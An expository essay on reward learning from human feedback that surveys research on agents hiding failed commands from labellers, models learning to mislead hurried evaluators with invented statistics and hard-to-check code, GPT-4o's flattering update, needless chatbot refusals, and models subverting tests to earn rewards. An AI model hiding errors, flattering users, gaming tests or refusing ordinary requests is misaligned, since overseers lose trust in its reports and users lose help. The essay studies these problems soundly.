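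### Training on appearances

In their model, a labeller sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$. From it they form a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind the observation. They then value what they see at the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

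The labeller compares these believed returns according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer fits a reward model as if the labeller had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given trajectory always produces the same observation, the reward model recovers $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ up to a constant. The optimal policies under this reward model are therefore those with the highest average $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, whose behaviour looks best to the labeller (Proposition 4.1). Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

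Suppose an agent runs a command to install software, and the command succeeds half the time. A success is worth 3. A failure that appears in the log is worth 0, because the user can deal with it. If the agent suppresses the log, the user doesn't notice the failure, and the outcome is worth −1. A labeller who sees a silent log thinks there is an 80% chance that the command succeeded, so they value it at $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 2.2$, even when the command failed. They correctly value a reported failure at 0, so they will prefer a silent failure to a reported one 90% of the time.

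| Agent's habit | True average return | Average return as the labeller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs every result | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Suppresses the log | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Training picks the agent that suppresses the log because the labeller believes, mistakenly rather than carelessly, that this agent's silent logs hide a success 80% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. More comparisons would only measure the 2.2 more precisely. A labeller who knew the true rate would value a silent log at 1, and training would then favour the honest agent. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, apparent and true average returns are equal if labellers know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about the environment. The researchers consider that case unrealistic.

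The researchers also assume that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula without the biases real people have. They call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To classify what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of misjudgement:

$$E^{+}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^{-}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

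The labeller overestimates a trajectory by $E^{+}$ and underestimates it by $E^{-}$. The averages of these errors over the trajectories a policy produces are $\bar E^{+}$ and $\bar E^{-}$. The policy's true average return is $J$, and its apparent average return is $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if labellers overestimate it more ($\bar E^{+}$ is higher) and it looks better to them ($J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is higher). The agent that suppresses its log fits this definition. Labellers overestimate its failed runs by 3.2, which averages to 1.6 over all runs, and they never overestimate the honest agent. The definition does not require any intent to deceive.

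*Overjustification* is the opposite fault. A policy overjustifies if, compared with the reference policy, labellers underestimate it less (lower $\bar E^{-}$) but its true return is also lower (lower $J$). Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting giving an adviser a detailed account of last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

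Theorem 4.5 applies when each state always produces the same observation. If $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy that does not look optimal to the labeller, and $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is a policy that looks optimal but isn't, then $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The reasoning is short. For every policy, the gap between apparent and true return is

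$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ has a higher apparent return $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower true return $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the gap between its apparent and true returns is larger. The gap can only be larger if $\bar E^{+}$ is higher or $\bar E^{-}$ is lower. A higher $\bar E^{+}$ together with the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^{-}$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

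The theorem gives no estimate of how much true return is lost. It also concerns exact optima, which a KL penalty stops developers from reaching. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which labellers overestimate the best policy, so overestimation alone does not show that training has failed.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 in the researchers' tests. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid an error. Suppose the installation works half the time and the labeller thinks a hidden error is 50% likely when the log doesn't mention CUDA. Trying the installation with a normal log is worth 3.5 on average, which matches the labeller's estimate. Hiding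 errors lowers the average to 3 but raises the labeller's estimate to 4.5, so training favours it.

This problem goes away if the labeller is more than about 83% sure that silence in the log means a hidden error, because suppressing errors then no longer looks better than logging them. But such suspicion causes a different problem when the installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the driver, for a return of 1. A labeller who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden error values the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with a normal log looks better, at −2.5, which is also its true return. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

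### When the developer knows what labellers believe

A developer who knew the labeller's beliefs could build them into the fitting procedure, by treating a choice as evidence about what the labeller thought had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much this would recover. Theorem 5.2 gives the answer for unlimited comparisons and exactly known beliefs. A return function $\tilde G$ explains all the labeller's choices if and only if

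$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. It averages to zero under each belief that the labeller might hold, and some reward function on states could produce it. If only $G' = 0$ meets both conditions, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains that no amount of data can remove.

In the silent-log example, the choices show that 80% of the value of a silent success plus 20% of the value of a silent failure is 2.2. The true values of 3 and −1 satisfy this, but so do 2 and 3. With the second pair, a silent failure is better than a silent success, so an agent trained on those values would try to fail silently. This ambiguity can therefore change which policy is best, whereas potential shaping, the main ambiguity in the identifiability theorems, never does.

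Sometimes a labeller's judgements of other logs resolve the ambiguity. In another example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, with a log that records only errors. A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. But the labeller's judgements of other logs determine the value of stopping after Python, so the value of installing NumPy without errors can be calculated by subtraction.

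Lang and colleagues tested the idea on these two tasks with a simulated labeller. They fitted one reward model in the ordinary way and another that accounted for the labeller's beliefs, then computed the best policy under each.

| Task and chance of success | Labeller's reading of silence | Ordinary method | Method that models beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden error | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
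| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden error | Normal log | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the labeller's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases, while the ordinary method gave it in none. Theorem 5.2 explains the one failure. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labeller's choices determine only an average of the two values. A reward function that gives extra reward for suppression therefore also fits those choices. The second case had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its correct result to luck. They also construct a case in which a reward function that fits the choices perfectly leads to worse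 behaviour than ignoring beliefs.

These are tiny problems with an artificial labeller whose beliefs the researchers chose. A real developer would have to estimate its labellers' beliefs. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that no ambiguity remains. In Skalse and Abate's results, by contrast, a discount rate that was off by 0.01 could reverse the advice. Even so, people's beliefs differ, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer system.

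### Answers that labellers see in full but cannot check

A labeller comparing two chatbot replies can read every word of both and still be unable to tell, for example, whether an attempted proof is correct. Lang and Forré extend the theory to this situation. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, and that a trajectory's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The labeller's judgement then depends on which features they believe are present.

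Suppose a labeller values correctness at 3 and clarity at 1. A clear but wrong answer is worth 1, but if the labeller rates its correctness at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, they will value it at $0.8 \times 3 + 1 = 3.4$. They will value another clear answer, whose correctness they rate at 0.2, at 1.6. A developer who knew both beliefs could divide the difference of 1.8 by 0.6 and find that correctness is worth 3 to this person. If the labeller thought all answers equally likely to be correct, their judgements would contain no information about how much they value correctness. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity about what a labeller values vanishes when the labeller's beliefs vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

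However, a reward model can't identify correct answers just from the fact that labellers value correctness. The theory assumes a description of which features each trajectory really has. Lang and Forré suggest getting this description from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which may contain the features people care about even if no one can list them. In theory, it would be enough if a linear formula could translate the model's features into the labeller's. This is a proposal for future experiments, and a developer would still need a model that represents correctness better than the labeller can judge it.

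### An experiment with hurried readers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for something like deceptive inflation in models judged by real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For 250 questions per task, people judged whether the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning were correct.

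For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens and decide which of two answers was right. The model's output contained one of the answers and an argument for it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used tests to imitate human judgement. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. This reward agreed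 with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
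| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved its answers more often, although correctness barely changed. On the reading task, their accuracy was close to chance even before training, and with one reward model it fell below chance. The evaluators did not put in less effort, as those who judged programs spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests.

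Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics or chose quotations that supported a wrong answer. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read. They also often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's accuracy improved and its errors misled people much less often.

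Later work has cast doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The training code cut the passages so short that in nearly nine out of ten cases the model could not have known the right answer, and the reward model scored the arguments without seeing any passage. The model could therefore do no better than make a persuasive guess. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with complete passages, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. The original pattern was also absent when they used the newer model and prompts without the complete passages.

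The dispute is not fully settled. The original team replied that it left the information out deliberately, to represent people who have no time to check a long text. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators and corrected only one of the three experiments. Their criticism therefore weakens the programming result less, although some problem descriptions were also cut short there. I would treat the reading results as evidence of what happens when a reward model cannot check an answer. That is closer to hidden context than to partial observability, because the reward model lacked the passage that the evaluators could see.

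### Giving labellers more to go on

If labellers reward answers that look correct, a developer can try to make accuracy easier to check. OpenAI and DeepMind both did this well before the theorem on deceptive inflation. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web. It had to collect references so that people could more easily judge whether its answers were accurate. OpenAI also warned that a sufficiently capable model would select sources that people find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. DeepMind's GopherCite took a similar approach in 2022, supporting its answers with quotations.

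References help labellers check facts but not spot subtle bugs, so OpenAI trained a model to point out errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, which is related to GPT-4. It receives a question and an answer and writes comments on specific passages of the answer. OpenAI trained it by a method similar to ChatGPT's, using contractors' rankings of several critiques of the same answer.

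This raises the original difficulty again, because a contractor who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it. OpenAI therefore had contractors insert the bugs themselves. A contractor added a subtle error to a program that ChatGPT had written, explained it, and checked that an existing critic overlooked it at least once in three attempts. The same person then ranked critiques of the altered program, already knowing the main thing a critique should catch. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained on unaltered programs performed worse.

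The labellers had far better conditions than the 2017 contractors, who watched video clips and took a few seconds per comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. They still missed many errors. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on programs with natural errors, and in more than 80% on programs with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", which is direct evidence that labellers in production rewarded answers for looking right.

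Critics can also introduce false beliefs. CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more imaginary ones. People who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI reported in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and that it was "beginning the work to integrate" such models into its labelling. These results concern the quality of critiques and do not show how much a chatbot improves when its labellers have such help.

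In the silent-log example, a critic that flagged the empty log might reduce the labeller's confidence in success from 80% to 20%. The labeller would then value the silent log at −0.2, slightly worse than an honest report of failure. The developer wouldn't need to know the labeller's beliefs or change the reward model, which may be why developers have found assisting labellers more appealing than modelling their beliefs.

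With an automatic check of the outcome, such as a unit test, a labeller doesn't need to spot the failure, but the check can also be incomplete. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained with an automatic reward learned to pass the two easiest tests, but its programs still failed on harder cases.

Labellers can miss more when they rate agents that browse the web or run commands. Lang and colleagues point out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers do not see the web pages the model has read. A developer can show labellers the complete record of an agent's actions, a summary, or only the result, and the risk described by the theorem depends heavily on this choice. However, a complete record may run to thousands of lines, so a hurried labeller may learn little more from it than from a summary.

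### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

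OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

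OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Partial observability explains part of what happened. A user who asks a model whether to leave a job sees the whole reply but not how the decision turns out. If they mistake its encouragement for sound judgement, they overestimate the reply, and training on their thumbs-up amounts to deceptive inflation. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits this explanation well. But some people may recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway, and seeing more would not change their rating because they hold no false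 belief.

Hidden context may also have contributed. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not a random sample of all users, and they want different things. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But differences in taste don't by themselves explain why the model moved towards flattery in particular.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI gave one signal too much weight. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 2 and a flattering one at 1, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0 and 1.5. If the thumbs signal has half weight, the totals are 2 and 1.75. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both replies equally often, the trained model flatters 8% of the time. If the thumbs signal has full weight, the totals are 2 and 2.5, and the model flatters more than 99% of the time. A modest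 change in weights can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour, even if what people see and want stays the same.

The weights explain why the behaviour changed in April, and the limits of users' judgement help explain why their signal favoured flattery. Those limits also explain why the trial with users was such a poor safeguard. The trial relied largely on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so whatever that signal had encouraged was likely to do well in it. OpenAI also had a separate assessment from expert testers, but discounted it.

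OpenAI's remedies mostly concern testing and release. It said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert impressions, and sometimes invite users to try a model before release. It also planned to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change comes closest to the theory, because a person who rates advice a month later has seen more of what it led to. OpenAI gave the incident as the reason for its changes and cited no result from reward-learning theory in either explanation.

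### Where the developers' reasons came from

McAleese and colleagues justify CriticGPT by arguing that, as models improve, even experts will be unable to judge their answers reliably, and that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human judgement could lead to dangerous behaviour. They place the work in *scalable oversight*, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people can't easily evaluate. Their method follows a 2022 paper by Saunders and co-authors at OpenAI, who trained models to write critiques. Lang and Forré trace the wider problem through work from 2016 to 2022, including proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

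Developers therefore knew of the worry that labels reward outputs for looking good well before Lang and colleagues stated it precisely in February 2024. That was about four months before OpenAI announced CriticGPT. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2017 robot hand and ChatGPT's use of the web as motivation. On this evidence, ideas passed from practice to theory at least as clearly as from theory to practice.

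Giving labellers references and critiques is a case of *parallel development*. Developers had begun to provide references and train critics before the theorem, and they said they continued because human evaluation is difficult. The more distinctive proposal, to model what labellers believe and correct the reward accordingly, has had *no visible effect* on published training methods. It would require developers to know labellers' beliefs in detail, and Theorem 5.2 shows that even this knowledge can leave the best behaviour undetermined.

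## Did theory lead developers to AI feedback and written rubrics?

Developers who gave labellers references and critiques still relied on a person to make the final choice. Over the same years, they handed many of those choices to AI judges, often given written criteria, and to programs that check answers. Each change bears on at least one of the four problems, so theory may have motivated it, but cost is a strong rival explanation. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more and an AI comparison less than $0.01.

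### A constitution in place of harm labels

Anthropic introduced its method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticises each answer against a written principle and rewrites the answer. Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge chooses between them using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic fits a reward model to these choices in the usual way and uses it to train the fine-tuned model further.

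People still judged responses for helpfulness but no longer for harm. Anthropic's reward model was trained on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so 43% of its data came from people.

Anthropic used the probability that an AI judge gave to each option as the training target. A single judgment of this kind can indicate the size of the score gap between two responses. For example, a 73% probability for one response implies a gap of 1. Human labellers' choices reveal the size of the gap only when the same pair is judged many times.

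The figure is useful only if the judge's confidence is meaningful. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and Anthropic got better behaviour by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%. A verdict of 99% would imply a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' scores, but the adjustment limited the gap implied by any single verdict to 0.41. Anthropic chose the range because it worked, so the spacing of the learned scores partly reflects that choice rather than anyone's preferences.

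Anthropic gave four reasons for the method. It wanted to explore whether AI systems could help supervise other AIs, to stop its assistant from giving evasive answers, to make the principles behind the assistant's behaviour more transparent, and to change those principles without collecting new human labels. None of these reasons concerns what one can infer about a reward from comparisons.

### Rules for a grader

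OpenAI added written rules to a reward model without replacing it. It mentioned rule-based reward models in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 and gave a full account in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). OpenAI breaks the behaviour it wants into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as whether it contains a brief apology or lectures the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total reward is then

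$$r_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r$ comes from a reward model trained for helpfulness and $w_i$ is the weight on statement $i$. OpenAI fits the weights to a small set of synthetic responses whose correct order follows from its rules.

Suppose a refusal that lectures the user scores 2 for helpfulness, a plain refusal scores 1.5, and lecturing has a weight of −1. If the grader assigns a 90% probability of lecturing to the first response and 10% to the second, the totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so the plain refusal scores higher. The developer can change this trade-off by editing one weight.

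OpenAI adopted AI feedback and written rubrics for practical reasons. Human safety labels go out of date when the policy changes, and replacing them is expensive. Vague instructions also leave labellers to fill the gaps with their own habits. In one case, some labellers preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. This is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, but OpenAI found it by looking at its labels.

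In OpenAI's tests, a model trained with the rules earned a combined score of 97.1 for avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels. The baseline refused too often. Other developers had the same problem in 2023, when chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert argues that RLHF itself should not be blamed for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines also set the balance between safety and other abilities. If so, a clearer standard might have improved the human labels too. OpenAI's comparison also does not separate the benefit of the rules from the benefit of an AI grader.

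### Rubrics and judges that write before scoring

A rubric applies the same idea to tasks with no simple policy, such as writing a research report. A person or a language model lists the criteria, and an AI judge decides whether the response meets each one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, write the usual score as a weighted average,

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

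where $a_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. Because the score runs from 0 to 1, it has no free constant for each prompt. But if each prompt has its own rubric, 0.6 for a poem and 0.6 for tax advice still need not mean the same thing.

Yes-or-no criteria also produce ties. If a rubric has four criteria weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the criteria weighted 4 and 2 scores 0.6, and so does one that meets those weighted 3, 2 and 1. Group-relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, so if every response in a group ties, the results are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

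Jiang and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using one commercial model to write rubrics and another to judge. Averaged over ten sets of test comparisons, the judge was right 71.3% of the time when it saw both responses together, but only 42.1% when it scored each response separately. Random guessing would do better than 42.1% on most of these tests, so ties presumably counted as failures. Their remedy replaces $a_k$ with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A confident "true" might then score 0.8 and a doubtful one 0.2, instead of both scoring 1.

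A generative reward model is an AI judge that writes an assessment before giving a score or a preference. In April 2025, DeepSeek described one that writes its own principles for each prompt, comments on the responses and then scores them. Running it several times and adding the scores improved its accuracy. Developers can inspect the written assessment, but it may leave out factors that affected the model's judgment.

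These methods often rely on comparisons indirectly. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a language model a preferred and a rejected response and ask it to write criteria that explain the difference. They keep a rubric only if the same model, using it, picks the preferred response. If labellers had favoured an answer for its length, a rubric that rewards "thoroughness" could pass this filter and make the bias look like a reasonable criterion.

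### When a program does the checking

In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes verifiable rewards as exact and says they avoid the need for a learned proxy for what people want. His main concern is whether the model's progress carries over to other tasks.

The case for avoiding a learned reward is practical. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment, which Lambert reproduces, researchers split a set of comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. DeepSeek cited this kind of reward hacking when it chose mechanical checks for the reasoning stage of R1. It also wanted to avoid retraining a reward model.

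A mechanical check has no labelling noise in the ordinary sense, but it is exact only about whether a program passed the test, and the developer wants a program that works. Wen and colleagues trained a model that learned to pass two easy tests with programs that failed harder ones. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that more capable models became better at exploiting flaws in their tasks, including by subverting the tests in coding problems.

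The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective helps explain why this is worst on hard problems. Suppose a reference model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, cheats the test in 1%, and fails otherwise. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, training nearly eliminates the failures. Cheating and honest passes earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 1 to 20, and the trained model cheats in about 5% of attempts. If the reference model still cheats in 1% of attempts but solves a harder problem honestly in only 0.1%, the trained model cheats in about 91% of attempts, because cheats outnumbered honest passes 10 to 1 from the start.

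### What developers reported using in 2025 and 2026

In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits among its training methods. In January 2026, it published a new constitution and said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. AI feedback based on written principles therefore remained part of Anthropic's method alongside human feedback, although these descriptions don't give the proportion of each.

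OpenAI has said that it used rule-based rewards from GPT-4 onwards. It describes o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, as trained by reinforcement learning and able to reason about the company's written safety policies when a prompt might be unsafe, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. During training, a judge model with access to the relevant policy scores the responses, so people don't need to write or label sample answers. OpenAI has also trained on users' reactions, as the GPT-4o episode showed, so some human judgements came from people other than its labellers.

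In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google said it had increased the computation used for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and generative reward models, which it described as more scalable sources of feedback. For safety training, Google combined a reward model fitted to human preferences with a prompted critic that graded responses against rubrics. Human comparisons therefore still mattered to Google, but the report doesn't show how much.

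DeepSeek gave more detail in the expanded account of R1 that it published in *Nature* in September 2025. Its reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. By December 2025, for DeepSeek-V3.2, it was using mechanical rewards for reasoning and, for general tasks, a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt.

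Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, took a similar approach with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot used automatic checks where it could. For open-ended tasks, the model judged pairs of its own responses against rubrics, and Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that had checkable answers. Some criteria were meant to block reward hacking, such as a rule against opening with praise for the user. Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics could favour confident answers even when the question was ambiguous.

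These accounts describe what goes into training but rarely how much of each component, so no one can calculate from them how much of frontier training relies on human comparisons. Lambert gave the best general description, based on informed judgement rather than measurement. He said in March 2026 that much of what people still call human feedback is now AI feedback. He added that human preferences "haven't gone away", although they get less attention from the industry and change more slowly than other parts of training. He also described an overall shift in computation towards verifiable rewards.

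Even a precise share would need careful interpretation, because a final training run with no new human labels can still depend heavily on old ones. An AI judge may have learned its standards from earlier human comparisons, and a rubric generator may have learned to reproduce people's choices.

### How well rubrics predict people's choices

The theory of hidden context suggests a reason to use rubrics. If labellers apply different criteria and the reward model's input doesn't show which, stating the criterion in the judge's input removes that uncertainty. In the grant example, a developer could write that an answer about college should mention aid the student might qualify for, and give that criterion a high weight. The judge would then favour answers that mention aid, even though most labellers are indifferent to it. But someone has to choose the criterion and its weight, and a bad choice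 leads to consistent errors.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how closely rubrics match people's choices. The team, from Tencent and two Chinese universities, collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports. It recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree. At least three of them compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. On a held-out tenth of the data, a general rubric written by people matched the experts' choice only 48.8% of the time, no better than chance.

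The table shows the accuracy of the alternatives. The columns name the model that judged the reports directly or wrote the rubrics.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each report without a rubric | 60.3% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Write a rubric for each query when prompted | 60.8% | 59.2% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Write a rubric after training on the experts' choices | not tested | not tested | 65.2% | 65.7% |

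Making the rubric specific to the query raised GPT-5's score by only half a point, or about three pairs in a test set of roughly 570. The smaller Qwen models clearly outperformed GPT-5 only after Lv and colleagues trained them to write rubrics that ranked the experts' favourite first. When the team trained them on an AI judge's opinion of the rubrics instead of the experts' choices, the models reached only 61.0% and 61.5%. Human comparisons therefore still mattered, even though the final judge used a rubric.

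The pairs were difficult by design, because the team kept only the two best reports for each query. The comparison therefore mostly tested whether the rubric could pick the better of two decent reports. The near-chance result does not mean that a general rubric cannot distinguish a good report from a bad one.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement among the experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. But, as with InstructGPT's labellers, the agreement rate alone does not show how many pairs are ambiguous. If each expert had an 83% chance of picking the better report in every pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a judge that always picked the better report would match the majority about 92% of the time. The remaining error might then reflect a weakness of the rubrics as well as ambiguous pairs. The experts agreed least on the arts and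 daily life and more on law, which suggests that taste explains some of the disagreement that a majority vote again hides.

The learned rubrics also worked better as training rewards. One model scored 41.8 on a public test of research reports before training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 with the learned ones. AI judges assigned these scores, so the improvement doesn't show that people would prefer the new reports.

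*OpenRubrics* provides evidence from a wider range of tasks. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that uses a generated rubric. It averaged 70.1% over ten sets of comparisons, while the best existing judge of similar size averaged 61.7%. They report this difference of 8.4 percentage points as an 8.4% improvement.

The gain came mostly from tests of whether a response had followed instructions. Accuracy on one of these rose from 56.3% to 76.1%, but on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of human preferences, it rose only from 65.2% to 67.0%. Adding rubrics to two commercial models had a similarly uneven effect, raising accuracy on precise instructions from 13.2% to 42.5% but lowering it on ordinary chat from 89.6% to 79.6%. A checklist helps most when the prompt already contains something close to one, and captures less of what labellers want when they are weighing tone against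 detail.

The training data for *OpenRubrics* includes human choices, but Liu and colleagues had two existing reward models rank the responses to some scientific and medical questions. A rubric learned from those rankings explains how the reward models rank responses, which may differ from how any person would rank them.

### The errors of AI judges

AI judges make errors of their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented several in the models of its time. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Repeating a list in different words could also make weaker judges rate an answer higher. To address order effects, Google and DeepSeek have both shown the responses in more than one order.

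Lambert summarises the difference between human and AI labels as noise against bias. Human labels vary a lot but are centred closer to what people want, while AI labels are consistent but may be consistently wrong. The results on misspecification explain why this matters. Suppose 55% of users prefer response A to B, but an AI judge is slightly biased towards B and picks A only 48% of the time. For $100, a developer can buy 100 human labels or 10,000 AI labels. There is about an 82% chance that a majority of the human labels will favour A, but a majority of the AI labels will almost certainly favour B.

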